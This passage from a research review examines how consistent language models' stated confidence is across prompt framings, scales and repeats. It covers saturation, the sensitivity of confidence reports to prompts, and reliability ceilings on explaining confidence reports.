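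The models' confidence ratings are probably worse than their decisions to answer or pass. On the 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues used to compare confidence measures, the models were right 28% of the time. At that accuracy, answering loses about 1.16 points on average, so many of the passes may have been good decisions on questions that the models should not have rated at 90.

This contradiction concerns how high the numbers are. A model that overstates all its confidence could pass on questions it rates 91 and answer those it rates 98, and its numbers would still rank the questions correctly. Only the correlation measures the ranking, and the yes-or-no format doesn't explain why it is so low. The models passed on between 23% and 36% of all questions, depending on what they did on the remaining 1,879. At those rates, a model that passed on exactly the questions it rated lowest, and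 never gave two questions the same number, could reach a Spearman correlation of 0.73 to 0.83.

Pooling might explain it, however. For example, two models might each get 100 questions. One states confidence from 95 to 99 and passes on half of its questions, while the other states confidence from 85 to 90 and passes on a tenth. Each passes only on the answers with its lowest confidence, so each is perfectly consistent. Across all 200 questions, though, the correlation between confidence and the decision to answer or pass is about −0.06, because the model with higher confidence also passes more often.

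The paper doesn't rule this out. Ghosh and colleagues also don't say whether the three formats concerned the same answer, or how many questions the correlations cover. The interval around −0.069 is about as wide as 2,300 independent questions would give, so the calculation may have used only part of the data or resampled it in groups. They published the raw outputs, so anyone can calculate each model's correlations separately. Until then, −0.069 is weak evidence that any single model ranks its answers differently under the two formats.

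The label agreed better with the decision than with the number, even though going from a number to a label changes only the scale, while going from a label to a decision also changes the task. This suggests that something is wrong with the numbers in particular.

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compares a percentage with a decision across many more models, but asks whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. The atlas contains answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test of 524 questions, in which they decided after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. For each model, Cacioli used AUROC to measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the 20 models, the two AUROCs had a Spearman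 correlation of 0.00.

A model whose decisions to keep or withdraw answers are informative is no more likely than others to give informative percentages. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the separate test, but its percentages on MMLU had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. Conversely, the decisions of three Gemma 3 models passed a screen for usable confidence, but their percentages had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565, at or close to chance.

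When Cacioli reduced the percentages to two values by splitting them at 90, the same three models failed the screen that their decisions had passed, so the coarser scale can't explain the Gemma result. The cause must be either the questions or the way the prompt asked for confidence. The comparison can't separate these because the two tests used different questions.

The correlation of 0.00 is also imprecise. With 20 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, and some of the AUROCs behind it are based on very few mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, made only six on the separate test. More importantly, the correlation is between models, so it can't show whether a given model ranks its own answers in the same order under both formats, and it doesn't measure the same thing as the 0.126 or the 0.88.

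The first version of the atlas described GPT-oss-120B as unusual, with an AUROC of 0.530. But the program that read the replies had inserted a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 questions. On the 518 replies that did contain a number, the AUROC was 0.800. If an error like that affected one framing but not another, the model would appear to disagree with itself.

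### Changing nothing

None of the correlations between framings above comes with a repeat of the same prompt to measure noise. The atlas contains one such repeat, in which Cacioli ran GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on the same questions three months later. GLM-5 was right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of the 598 questions in both runs, but its stated confidence correlated at only 0.71 between the runs.

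The correlation of 0.71 between GLM-5's reports three months apart is lower than the correlation between two different wordings for GPT-5 and Sonnet. The provider may have changed something during those three months, so the noise within a single day could be much smaller. But a researcher who tested GLM-5 with one wording in spring and another in summer could find a correlation of 0.71 even if the wording had no effect.

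Noise limits how well two framings can agree, so the wording correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 imply that repeats of those prompts would correlate at about that level or better. For the Qwen2.5 models, noise could explain all of the disagreement between number and label only if repeats of those formats correlated at about 0.13 on average. That would be remarkably low, but no one has reported the actual correlation.

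### The results side by side

| What changed | Study | Models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, rerun after three months | Cacioli | GLM-5 | 598 | Correlation 0.71 |
| Wording of a request for a number | *Look It Up* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | Pearson 0.88, or 0.86 with web search |
| Wording of a request for a number | *Look It Up* | GPT-5 | 100 | Pearson 0.85, or 0.84 with web search |
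| Wording, number scale and verbal phrases | Xia and colleagues | Drawn from 11 models, 7B and larger | Four datasets of 1,000 | Robustness 0.913, which is not a correlation |
| 1-to-10 ratings against a verbal scale | Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Study of 12 models, 3B and larger | A few representative tasks | Ratings described as unchanged |
| Number against label | Ghosh and colleagues | Five Qwen2.5 models, 0.5B to 7B | 500 per model and dataset | Spearman 0.126 |
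| Label against answer-or-pass | Ghosh and colleagues | Same five | Same | Spearman 0.247 |
| Number against answer-or-pass | Ghosh and colleagues | Same five | Same | Spearman −0.069 |
| Percentage against keep-or-withdraw | Cacioli | 20 models | 1,500 and 524, different questions | Spearman 0.00 between models |

Only the rows from *Look It Up* and the Qwen2.5 audit are correlations between framings over individual questions, and the two sets of results differ in almost every other respect. The high correlations are between two numerical reports from large commercial models, while the low ones are between a number, a label and a decision from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Two explanations fit these results equally well. One is that rewording a request reduces agreement only a little and changing the format reduces it a lot, whatever the model. The other is that small models give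 unstable reports under any change, while large models would stay consistent even across formats.

The patterns Xia and colleagues describe suggest that both explanations are partly true. Larger models agreed better across requests, and agreement was better among numerical requests than between numbers and phrases. This is the most useful evidence of the group because it varies the model and the request within one study, but it doesn't settle how much each contributes, and the description covers only some of the 11 models. The study also has no answer-or-pass format, so it can't show whether a large model's decisions would follow its numbers. Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would, since they found that models barely pass more often when penalties rise, though this result concerns where models set the threshold more than how they rank answers.

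There is little evidence for the newest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was included in the wording check. For Claude Sonnet 5, there are only the average changes of 0.04 to 0.08 that Meyer and colleagues measured, which don't show how well the rankings agree. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is in the atlas, but the atlas compares formats between models. None of these studies correlates numerical confidence with a label or a decision over the same answers for any of the three models.

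Two inexpensive experiments would fill the gap. The first would give GPT-5 or a newer model the three formats from the Qwen2.5 audit, with the answers held fixed. If the model's number, label and decision agreed well, model size or training would be the better explanation for the low figures. The second would give the Qwen2.5 models the two wordings from *Look It Up*. If their two numbers agreed well, the better explanation would be the change of format.

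## What makes the reports disagree?

A uniform shift in stated confidence leaves the correlation between framings unchanged, so low agreement must come from something that reorders answers, creates ties or adds noise. Recent experiments have varied several possible causes separately. Saturation is the obvious one to consider first, because nearly all the stated confidence scores in Ghosh and colleagues' audit of Qwen2.5 models were 90 or higher.

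### Saturation

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) measured how often small models report near-maximum confidence. Seven instruction-trained open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable reports were 95 or higher, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Cacioli had registered a prediction before collecting the data that the average would exceed 60%. High accuracy can't explain the result, since five of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right.

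Cacioli then applied a screen adapted from clinical personality tests. It counts reports of 50 or more as high and the rest as low, and a model's reports fail if

- they have fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of them are on the same side of 50
- at least 95% of wrong answers get high confidence
- at least half of correct answers get low confidence
- correct answers get low confidence more often than wrong ones do, by over 5 percentage points.

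The last three rules also require a confidence interval that clearly shows the failure. All seven models failed the first check. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never output a number below 50.

The screen would also fail a model that spread its reports evenly from 55 to 100 and ranked its answers perfectly, because every report would count as high. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the ranking is worthless. The seven models' AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which is poor but above chance. Cacioli also found that the reports, averaged over the models, correlated at 0.50 with the difficulty of the questions, so the few lower reports did carry information.

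Saturation makes the correlation depend on very few answers, though it doesn't reorder answers by itself. Suppose that under each of two framings, 92% of answers get a confidence of 99 and the rest get 60, and that half of the answers that get 60 under one framing also get 60 under the other. The framings agree on 92% of answers, but their correlation is only 0.46. With 524 questions, about 42 answers get 60 under each framing, and the correlation depends entirely on which ones they are.

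### The scale

Larger models also concentrate their reports on a few high numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

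Dai and Wang repeated the questions with confidence scales that ended at 5, 10, 20 and 50. They compared the scales using meta-d′, which measures, in standard deviations, how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of any general tendency to report high or low numbers. They also divided meta-d′ by d′, which measures performance on the task itself, to adjust for differences in difficulty.

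The 0-to-20 scale did slightly better than the 0-to-100 scale for every model. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The 0-to-5 scale gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model.

It is odd that a coarser scale would help, because rounding a precise confidence number creates ties and normally makes it somewhat harder to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the gain is real, the models must be doing something that rounding can't, either ordering some answers differently on the two scales or separating answers on the shorter scale that tie on the longer one.

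However, some of the gain may come from the measure. Dai and Wang count a report as high when it exceeds 90% of the scale's range, or 95% in a second version. With the 90% threshold, only 10 counts as high on the 0-to-10 scale, while both 19 and 20 count on the 0-to-20 scale. Changing the scale can therefore change which answers count as high, even if the model only rounds its confidence to fit the new scale. They also use the confidence reports to compute d′, so dividing by it may not fully remove differences in difficulty.

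Moving the bottom of the scale has a simpler effect. A model that reported 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 should report 92 on a scale from 60 to 100 to keep the same relative position. Dai and Wang found that models adapted little to such changes and kept their reports near the top. If a model reports 90 on both scales, converting the reports to a range from 0 to 1 gives 0.90 for the first and 0.75 for the second. This shift alone would lower the average converted report without changing the order of the reports. But discrimination also fell when the range was very narrow, which a uniform shift doesn't explain.

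A new scale can stop a model from answering the question. Cacioli also tried ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt had the model classify its confidence in "the answer above" without explanation, and many replies probably contained a class but no answer. Llama 3.1 8B still got 65% right, but only 31% of its replies were readable. We can't tell from this experiment whether words produce a different ranking from numbers, because the models rarely gave both an answer and a class.

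### Remarks and examples in the prompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether the user's attitude affects confidence, as part of a larger comparison of stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their main finding was that the two measures are only weakly related. Across individual questions in a multiple-choice task, the correlation averaged 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when they first averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt, so the averages overstate how well the two agree on individual answers.

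The attitude test used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks. Before the task, the prompt included a short remark, such as "Your last answer was perfect", a claim that the last answer was full of mistakes, or a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate variant, the prompt instructed the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities.

| Added text | Average confidence, 0 to 10 | Correlation with token probability |
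|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark raised confidence, by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. Approval raised it most, but even criticism raised it, although a rational reporter would become less confident after evidence of past mistakes. The instruction had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

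A uniform rise would not have lowered the correlations with token probability. The remarks may have reordered the reports, pushed them against the ceiling or changed the token probabilities, since the models answered again each time. But the lower correlations say very little about how much reordering took place. If two sets of reports correlate with the same third quantity at *r*₁ and *r*₂, their highest possible correlation with each other is

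*r*₁*r*₂ + √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

If the token probabilities stayed the same, correlations of 0.266 and 0.146 with token probability allow the correlation between the reports with and without criticism to be anywhere from −0.91 to 0.99. The two sets of reports could therefore have been in almost the same order or in very different orders. Zhang and colleagues compared each set of reports with token probability and not with the other sets, so their experiment shows that the average rose but not whether the order changed.

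The confidence values in the prompt's examples also affected the reports. Some prompts contained two solved questions with a confidence already filled in. When both examples had the same confidence, the models' reports varied less. An example with very high confidence pushed reports towards 8 to 10. Some saturation may therefore come from the researcher's template, and two prompts that differ only in their examples can produce different numbers of ties.

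### What the confidence refers to

An instruction can also change the thing that a model is supposed to be confident about. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight model configurations 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, along with a document that named a wrong answer. The models had to reason step by step, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answer. The instructions came in three versions:

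- The model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation, and the user then cited the document as a source.
- The model had to answer from the document alone.
- The model had to answer from its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

When told to use only the document, the models followed it in 98% of cases, so their ratings reflected confidence in the document. Under the other instructions, the ratings could instead reflect confidence in what the models had learned in training.

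Jeripity Venkata correlated each model's confidence with whether it followed the document. A negative correlation means the model followed the document more often when it was less confident. Across all replies, the correlation was between −0.16 and −0.23 for six configurations, but −0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 for Claude with extended reasoning. On obscure questions, excluding the document-only replies, Claude's correlation was −0.59. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the relationship changes direction depending on the instruction. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude often followed the false document and reported high confidence, and these replies supposedly cancelled out the negative relationship in the others.

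The published figures don't establish this reversal. The −0.59 includes the replies to the own-knowledge instruction, and Jeripity Venkata gives no separate correlation for them. GPT-4o's correlation also weakened, from −0.73 on the same subset to −0.23 over all replies. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the document-only replies and to the lack of variation on famous questions. The same explanation could account for much of Claude's result.

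In an invented example, a model under the own-knowledge instruction follows the document on 50 questions with a confidence of 2 and rejects it on 50 with a confidence of 5. The correlation between following the document and confidence is −1. Adding 100 document-only replies that all follow the document with a confidence of 5 changes the correlation over all 200 replies to −0.33, even though the first 100 replies are the same.

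The study gives good reason not to combine these ratings. They are all numbers from 1 to 5, but they don't measure confidence in the same thing. The models also rated their confidence before giving the final answer, so they may have rated the answer their reasoning pointed to and then given a different one.

It also shows that a wide spread of reports does not guarantee a useful correlation. Claude's ratings varied more than any other model's. One Gemini configuration gave the highest rating in 91% of its replies, but its overall correlation with following the document was −0.21.

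### One estimate or five

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared asking for one probability with asking for five. The probabilities were for statements about everyday scenes, not the models' own answers, so they weren't confidence reports as defined here. The experiment is still useful because it repeated some prompts, which lets us compare the effect of a framing with noise.

Jhang gave a model the description of a scene and asked for the probability that a statement about it was true. In separate calls, the model also received a sentence that human annotators had written to make the statement either more or less likely. Jhang used two prompts, one requesting a single probability and the other requesting five probabilities with weights, and combined the five into a weighted average. Jhang tested 15 model configurations, three of which appear below. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol ran inside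 a coding tool, where Jhang couldn't control the system prompt or the sampling settings.

| Measure | Prompt | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of probabilities at 5% or below, or 95% or above | One estimate | 29.6% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| | Five estimates | 4.3% | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Average movement in the expected direction, in points | One estimate | 18.6 | 20.0 | 25.3 |
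| | Five estimates | 10.7 | 6.3 | 22.8 |
| Average difference between two identical calls, in points | One estimate | 9.6 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| | Five estimates | 7.7 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme probabilities in all 15 configurations. It also made the two small models respond much less to new information. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average movement hardly changed (difference of 0.5 points, interval −0.3 to 1.3).

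The five estimates changed the direction of many movements in the small models. If they had only pulled the probabilities towards the middle, the movements would have become smaller but kept their direction. The share of movements in the wrong direction rose from about 15% to 29% for Qwen3 and from 16% to 40% for OLMo-2. For gpt-6.1-sol it stayed between 9% and 10%.

Noise probably explains a large part of this for OLMo-2. When the model was asked for five estimates, two identical calls differed by 9.5 points on average, more than the 6.3 points by which a new sentence typically moved the probability. If the noise is normally distributed and the true movement is always 6.3 points, noise alone would make about 30% of movements go the wrong way. But noise largely cancels out over some 240 scenes, so the loss of 13.7 points in OLMo-2's average movement (interval 11.2 to 16.1) must come from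 the request for five estimates itself.

The repeats also give a rough idea of how repeatable a single estimate is for each model. Jhang calculated the movement twice for each of 20 scenes. The two values differed by an average of 5.7 points for Qwen3, 7.2 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol, while the standard deviation between scenes was 15 to 24 points. If the noise is normally distributed, these figures imply correlations between repeated measurements of about 0.91, 0.93 and 0.98, respectively. If confidence reports were similarly repeatable, noise could not explain correlations near zero between framings.

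The measured movement also depends on how the researcher combines the five estimates. For gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary average gave 5.9 points less movement than the single estimate, and the weighted average gave 2.3 points less. The estimate with the highest weight gave 1.7 points more, although that difference could be due to chance. All three results come from the same replies, so they differ because of the conversion, not the model.

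Jhang also varied how the prompt introduced the new sentence, with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations, stated confidence moved less after hearsay, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This difference doesn't indicate unreliability, because a rational reporter would also give less weight to an anonymous claim. But hearsay also increased the share of movements in the wrong direction, for example from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol. Giving a claim less weight should shrink a movement without reversing it, although noise can more easily reverse a smaller movement.

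### Replies that a program can't read

Most studies use a program to extract the confidence from the model's reply. Its success can depend on a part of the prompt that has nothing to do with confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions under five wordings and then received the same follow-up request for a number between 0 and 1.

With one wording of the question, the program could read only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of Mistral-7B's confidence reports on three datasets. With three of the other wordings, it could read at least 80% of the reports in 12 of 15 combinations of wording and dataset. The researchers limited the confidence reply to eight tokens, which may have cut off some replies before they reached a number.

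The form of the confidence request also mattered. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, some combinations still fell below 80%, but not exactly the same ones. The main result on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, stayed the same, with all five main models still overconfident.

Leaving out unreadable replies can bias a comparison. In Cacioli's screen, the program could not read 18.8% of the replies with correct answers and 10.1% of those with wrong ones, so wrong answers were overrepresented in the remaining sample. If another framing loses different answers, the two framings have to be compared on the answers that remain in both, and those answers may not be typical.

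Filling the gaps with a default value is worse, as the 50s inserted in the first version of Cacioli's atlas showed. The damage is greatest when the reports are saturated. Suppose two framings give identical reports with an average of 95 and a standard deviation of 5. If a program replaces a random 10% of the reports in one framing with 50, their correlation falls from 1 to 0.31, even though the model put the answers in the same order under both framings.

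### What better prompts could fix

Some of this disagreement comes from poor measurement. Researchers can allow longer replies, keep the original text, leave failed readings blank and average repeated calls. They can also keep very high example numbers out of the prompt and try a 0-to-20 scale. If the model has a stable ranking that the original prompts failed to capture, these changes should bring the reports from two framings closer together.

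More varied reports don't by themselves show that a fix has worked. The five-estimate prompt nearly eliminated extreme probabilities for OLMo-2 but made the model respond much less to evidence. Zhang and colleagues also found that more varied reports tended to correlate better with token probability but differed more from it in value. A better test is whether the new reports agree more closely with their own repeats, with reports from other framings and with correctness.

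Approval and irrelevant remarks are harder to classify. They provide no evidence about the new answer, so any change they cause in the ranking is an error. Researchers can leave them out of prompts, but users will still include them. A ranking that holds only without such remarks may therefore be repeatable in an experiment but unreliable in use.

Other differences should remain however good the prompts are. Confidence in a document differs from confidence in the model's own knowledge, and hearsay deserves less weight than an established fact. Averaging over these requests would mix different quantities, so a researcher should state which quantity the reports are meant to measure before comparing them.

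The low correlations in the Qwen2.5 audit may have both kinds of cause. A better prompt might correct the near-ceiling confidence numbers, but the penalty in the answer-or-pass format would still affect when the model passes. A fairer comparison would first obtain confidence numbers that vary between questions and stay similar when a question is repeated, then check whether the model passes on the questions where its confidence is lowest.

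## How much can be explained when reports disagree?

Better prompts can bring reports from different framings closer together, but some disagreement may remain. That disagreement limits how much of the reports can be explained by a single quantity that stays the same however the user asks, such as an internal estimate of how likely "1869" is to be right. Other kinds of explanation can explain much more, even when two framings don't agree at all.

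### The limit for two framings

Start by subtracting each framing's average from its reports, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Each report is then the sum of two parts:

report under A = shared component + remainder A

report under B = shared component + remainder B

The remainder combines the answer-by-framing interaction with the noise. Assume for now that the framings are equally good measures, so their remainders have the same variance. Assume also that each remainder is unrelated to the other and to the shared component. The limit follows in four steps:

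1. Only the shared component makes the two reports vary together, so their covariance equals its variance.
2. The variance of each report is the variance of the shared component plus the variance of the remainder.
3. The cross-framing correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance of a report. It therefore equals the reliability, the share of a report's variance that comes from the shared component.
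4. An explanation that uses only the shared component can't predict the remainder. At best it gets the shared component exactly right, which explains a share *r* of the variance.

The ceiling on explained variance is therefore *r*, and the highest possible correlation between the explanation's predictions and the reports is √*r*.

Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.126 between the number and the label. Even a perfect account of what the two share could reach an R² of at most 0.126 and a correlation with the reports of at most 0.35, leaving 87% of the variance unexplained. These limits apply to the ranks of the reports, not to their values. The two wordings tested on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at about 0.86, which gives limits of 0.86 for R² and 0.93 for the correlation.

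The psychologist Charles Spearman laid the groundwork for this calculation in 1904, in a paper that, according to PMC Lab, introduced the idea of reliability. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives his formula in modern notation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If X is the confidence report and Y is a perfect, noise-free explanation, the true correlation and the reliability of Y are both 1, so the observed correlation is √*r*, where *r* is the reliability of the report. Psychologists call the drop from the true correlation to the observed one attenuation. Spearman (1910) pointed out that a longer series of measurements does not reduce it.

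### Squaring once too often

The correlation of 0.126 is itself the share of the variance in the labels that the shared component explains. Researchers usually square a correlation to get explained variance, but here the square, 0.016, is the share that the numbers explain. It is lower because the numbers also have a remainder of their own. With a correlation of 0.86, the ceiling is 0.86, and squaring would wrongly lower it to 0.74.

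*Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a review of attractiveness ratings, covers the case of two noisy measures. If the ratings have a retest reliability of 0.73, two sets of ratings can't be expected to correlate above 0.73, even if the underlying judgements are identical. A noise-free predictor could correlate with one set at up to √0.73, or about 0.85.

The same confusion affects noise ceilings, which estimate how well a model could match noisy data. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) compares models with averaged human ratings and uses the square root of the averages' reliability as the highest correlation an ideal model could reach. It separately reports how well one rater agrees with the average of the others, because one person's ratings contain noise that an ideal model's predictions would not.

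*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people understand abstract concepts, treats the correlation between two panels of human raters as the highest that a noiseless model could be expected to reach. This limit is too low, because a second, equally noisy panel would reach it. If two panels correlate at 0.81, a noiseless model could correlate with either one at 0.90.

### How close an explanation comes to its ceiling

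How good an R² of 0.09 is depends on how much of the variance can be explained at all. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of which problems models get better at after reinforcement learning, divides the squared correlation by the reliability to get the share of the explainable variance. Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.30 with a model's numerical confidence, and the reliability is the correlation between the confidence reported under two framings. The probe explains 71% of the explainable variance if that reliability is 0.126, but only about 10% if it is 0.86.

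This division makes sense only if the probe relies on the shared component. A probe trained on reports from one prompt may also learn that prompt's remainder. If its R² were 0.40 when the ceiling was 0.126, either the probe would be predicting something specific to the prompt or the assumptions behind the ceiling would be wrong.

The correction is also sensitive to the reliability value used. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) examines survey answers that GPT gives on behalf of invented respondents. For GPT's answers about responsibility for the climate, the R² was 0.913, and dividing it by their reliability of 0.947 gives 0.964. For people's own answers, the R² was 0.216. The study corrects this to 0.308 if reliability is assumed to be 0.7 and to 0.431 if it is assumed to be 0.5, a difference of 12 percentage points.

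The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulates psychological tasks whose true correlation is 0.80, and the corrected correlations range from 0.38 to 1.72. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. Suppose the probe has a correlation of 0.30 with a report whose reliability is 0.126. If the probe is treated as noise-free and both estimates have a standard error of 0.03, roughly what 1,000 questions would provide, the corrected correlation is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.10. The probe could therefore capture anywhere from a third of the shared component to all of it.

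*Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and dividing by their upper confidence bounds. In the example, this lowers the corrected correlation from 0.85 to 0.70. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain responses, sets a minimum reliability of 0.10, which only 18 of its 36 reliability summaries met. The 0.126 for number and label would be just above that minimum.

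Noise doesn't always explain a weak correlation. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate what people in 90 societies find acceptable, then compared the estimates with survey results. The average correlations were 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in repeated model answers raised them only to 0.26 to 0.40, so they were weak mainly for other reasons.

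### When one framing is a better measure

Framings can differ in how closely they follow the shared quantity. A label may follow it closely while a saturated number hardly follows it at all. If the parts of two reports that the shared quantity doesn't explain are uncorrelated, the reports correlate with each other at the product of their correlations with that quantity. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* confirms this with a simulation in which two methods that correlate with a target at 0.9 and 0.8 correlate with each other at 0.72 on average.

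A correlation of 0.126 therefore determines only the product of the two framings' correlations with the shared quantity. The label could correlate with that quantity at 0.90 and the number at 0.14, or the other way round. The shared quantity would then explain 81% of the variance in one framing and 2% in the other. When the two correlations differ, *r* is still an upper limit on the geometric mean of the two R² values, but one of those values can exceed it.

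A third framing separates them. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three framings' correlations with the shared quantity, then *r*(AB) = *ab*, *r*(AC) = *ac* and *r*(BC) = *bc*, so

reliability of A = *a*² = *r*(AB) × *r*(AC) / *r*(BC).

With correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the reliability of A is 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.64 for B and 0.49 for C.

Epidemiologists call this the method of triads. *Validity of self-reported sleep duration in the Cancer Prevention Study– 3* applied it to a survey, a diary and a wearable device, none of which measures sleep perfectly. The method assumes that each measure increases linearly with the true value and that the measures' errors are independent. The second assumption is doubtful for sleep, because a person who counts time in bed as sleep may do so in both the survey and the diary. Confidence reports from different prompts could also share errors.

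For the Qwen2.5 models, the correlations were 0.126 between number and label, −0.069 between number and decision, and 0.247 between label and decision. The reliability of the number comes out as

0.126 × (−0.069) / 0.247 = −0.035.

A reliability is a share of variance, so it can't be negative. The label and the decision also get impossible values, −0.45 and −0.14. So a model with one quantity plus unrelated noise does not fit these three correlations.

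Impossible estimates can result from chance when the true value lies near a limit. In *Ant colony optimization for parallel test assembly*, three short versions of a test had estimated true correlations of 1.01 to 1.04, and fixing them at 1 barely worsened the model's fit. The reliability estimate of −0.035 is also close to a limit, in this case zero. But if the true reliability were zero, the number couldn't correlate with the label, and it does so at 0.126.

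A fairer check is how far the correlations are from a pattern that the shared quantity could produce. If the label measured that quantity perfectly, the number and the decision should correlate at 0.126 × 0.247, or 0.031. With an imperfect label, they should correlate more strongly. The measured correlation was −0.069 (95% interval −0.111 to −0.030), which is about 0.10 below 0.031. The gap is small, but sampling error in that one correlation is unlikely to account for it.

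The answer-or-pass format doesn't explain the negative correlation either. Thresholds and ties can weaken a correlation, but they can't make it negative when both reports tend to rise with the same quantity. If one of the reports tended to fall as that quantity rose, two of the three correlations would be negative, but only one is. Pooling the models and question sets could still have made that correlation negative, so the result doesn't show that any single Qwen2.5 model fails the test.

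Passing the test is only modest evidence for a single quantity, because with three framings, any correlations that give reliabilities between 0 and 1 fit the model exactly. A fourth framing, D, makes the test stricter, because *r*(AB) × *r*(CD), *r*(AC) × *r*(BD) and *r*(AD) × *r*(BC) should all be equal, apart from sampling error.

### A limit without assumptions about the remainders

The remainders may also be correlated. If they rise and fall together, *r* is higher than the true reliability and the ceiling is too high, while if they move in opposite directions, *r* is too low. For example, a label prompt might make a model more confident about dates while an answer-or-pass prompt makes it more cautious about them. Suppose the shared component makes up 30% of the variance and the remainders correlate at −0.25. The reports then correlate at only 0.125, even though the shared component still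 explains 30% of the variance.

A looser limit holds whatever the remainders do. It starts from the correlation matrix, a table of every framing's correlation with every other, with ones on the diagonal. Suppose a researcher may assign any number to each answer and then predict each framing's reports from it with a straight line. Averaged over the framings, R² can be at most

largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / number of framings.

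When the reports are rescaled so that each framing has a variance of 1, the largest eigenvalue is the most total variance across framings that any single weighted sum of the reports can explain. This sum is called the first principal component. No number from outside the reports can explain more, because only the part of it that matches some weighted sum of the reports helps to predict them.

For two framings, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + *r* when *r* is positive, so a correlation of 0.126 gives a limit of 0.56, compared with the earlier ceiling of 0.126. The limit is higher because the researcher may now choose a number that contains both remainders, such as the average of the two rescaled reports. That average would explain half the variance in each report even if the framings were uncorrelated.

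The correlation matrix for the three Qwen2.5 formats has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.25, so the limit is 0.42, only a little above the 0.33 it would be if the formats were uncorrelated. In that case, a researcher could reach 0.33 by using one format's own reports as the number, which would explain everything in that format and nothing in the other two.

The 0.42 is also an average of very different values. The number that achieves this average explains about 67% of the variance in the labels and 54% in the decisions, but only 4% in the 0-to-100 reports. The labels and decisions share something that is almost entirely absent from the numerical reports.

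The restriction to straight lines is necessary because a single number can store several reports in its digits without being what anyone would call the model's confidence. For example, 9541 could stand for a report of 95, the fourth label and a decision to answer. A rule that decodes the digits would recover all three reports exactly, whatever their correlations.

### What the limits do not rule out

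None of this limits an explanation that can take the prompt into account. If a model generates text without randomness, its weights and the prompt fully determine the report, apart from the small hardware effects described earlier. Someone who reran the computation would predict every report under every framing, with an R² of 1 whether the framings correlated at 0.86 or at −0.069. Rerunning the computation would explain very little in the ordinary sense, but it shows that reports can differ between framings without being random.

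With random sampling, the correlation between repeats of a prompt is the ceiling for any explanation of that prompt's reports. In the earlier invented example, an explanation that used only the shared component could reach 0.50, and one that also included the interaction could reach 0.80.

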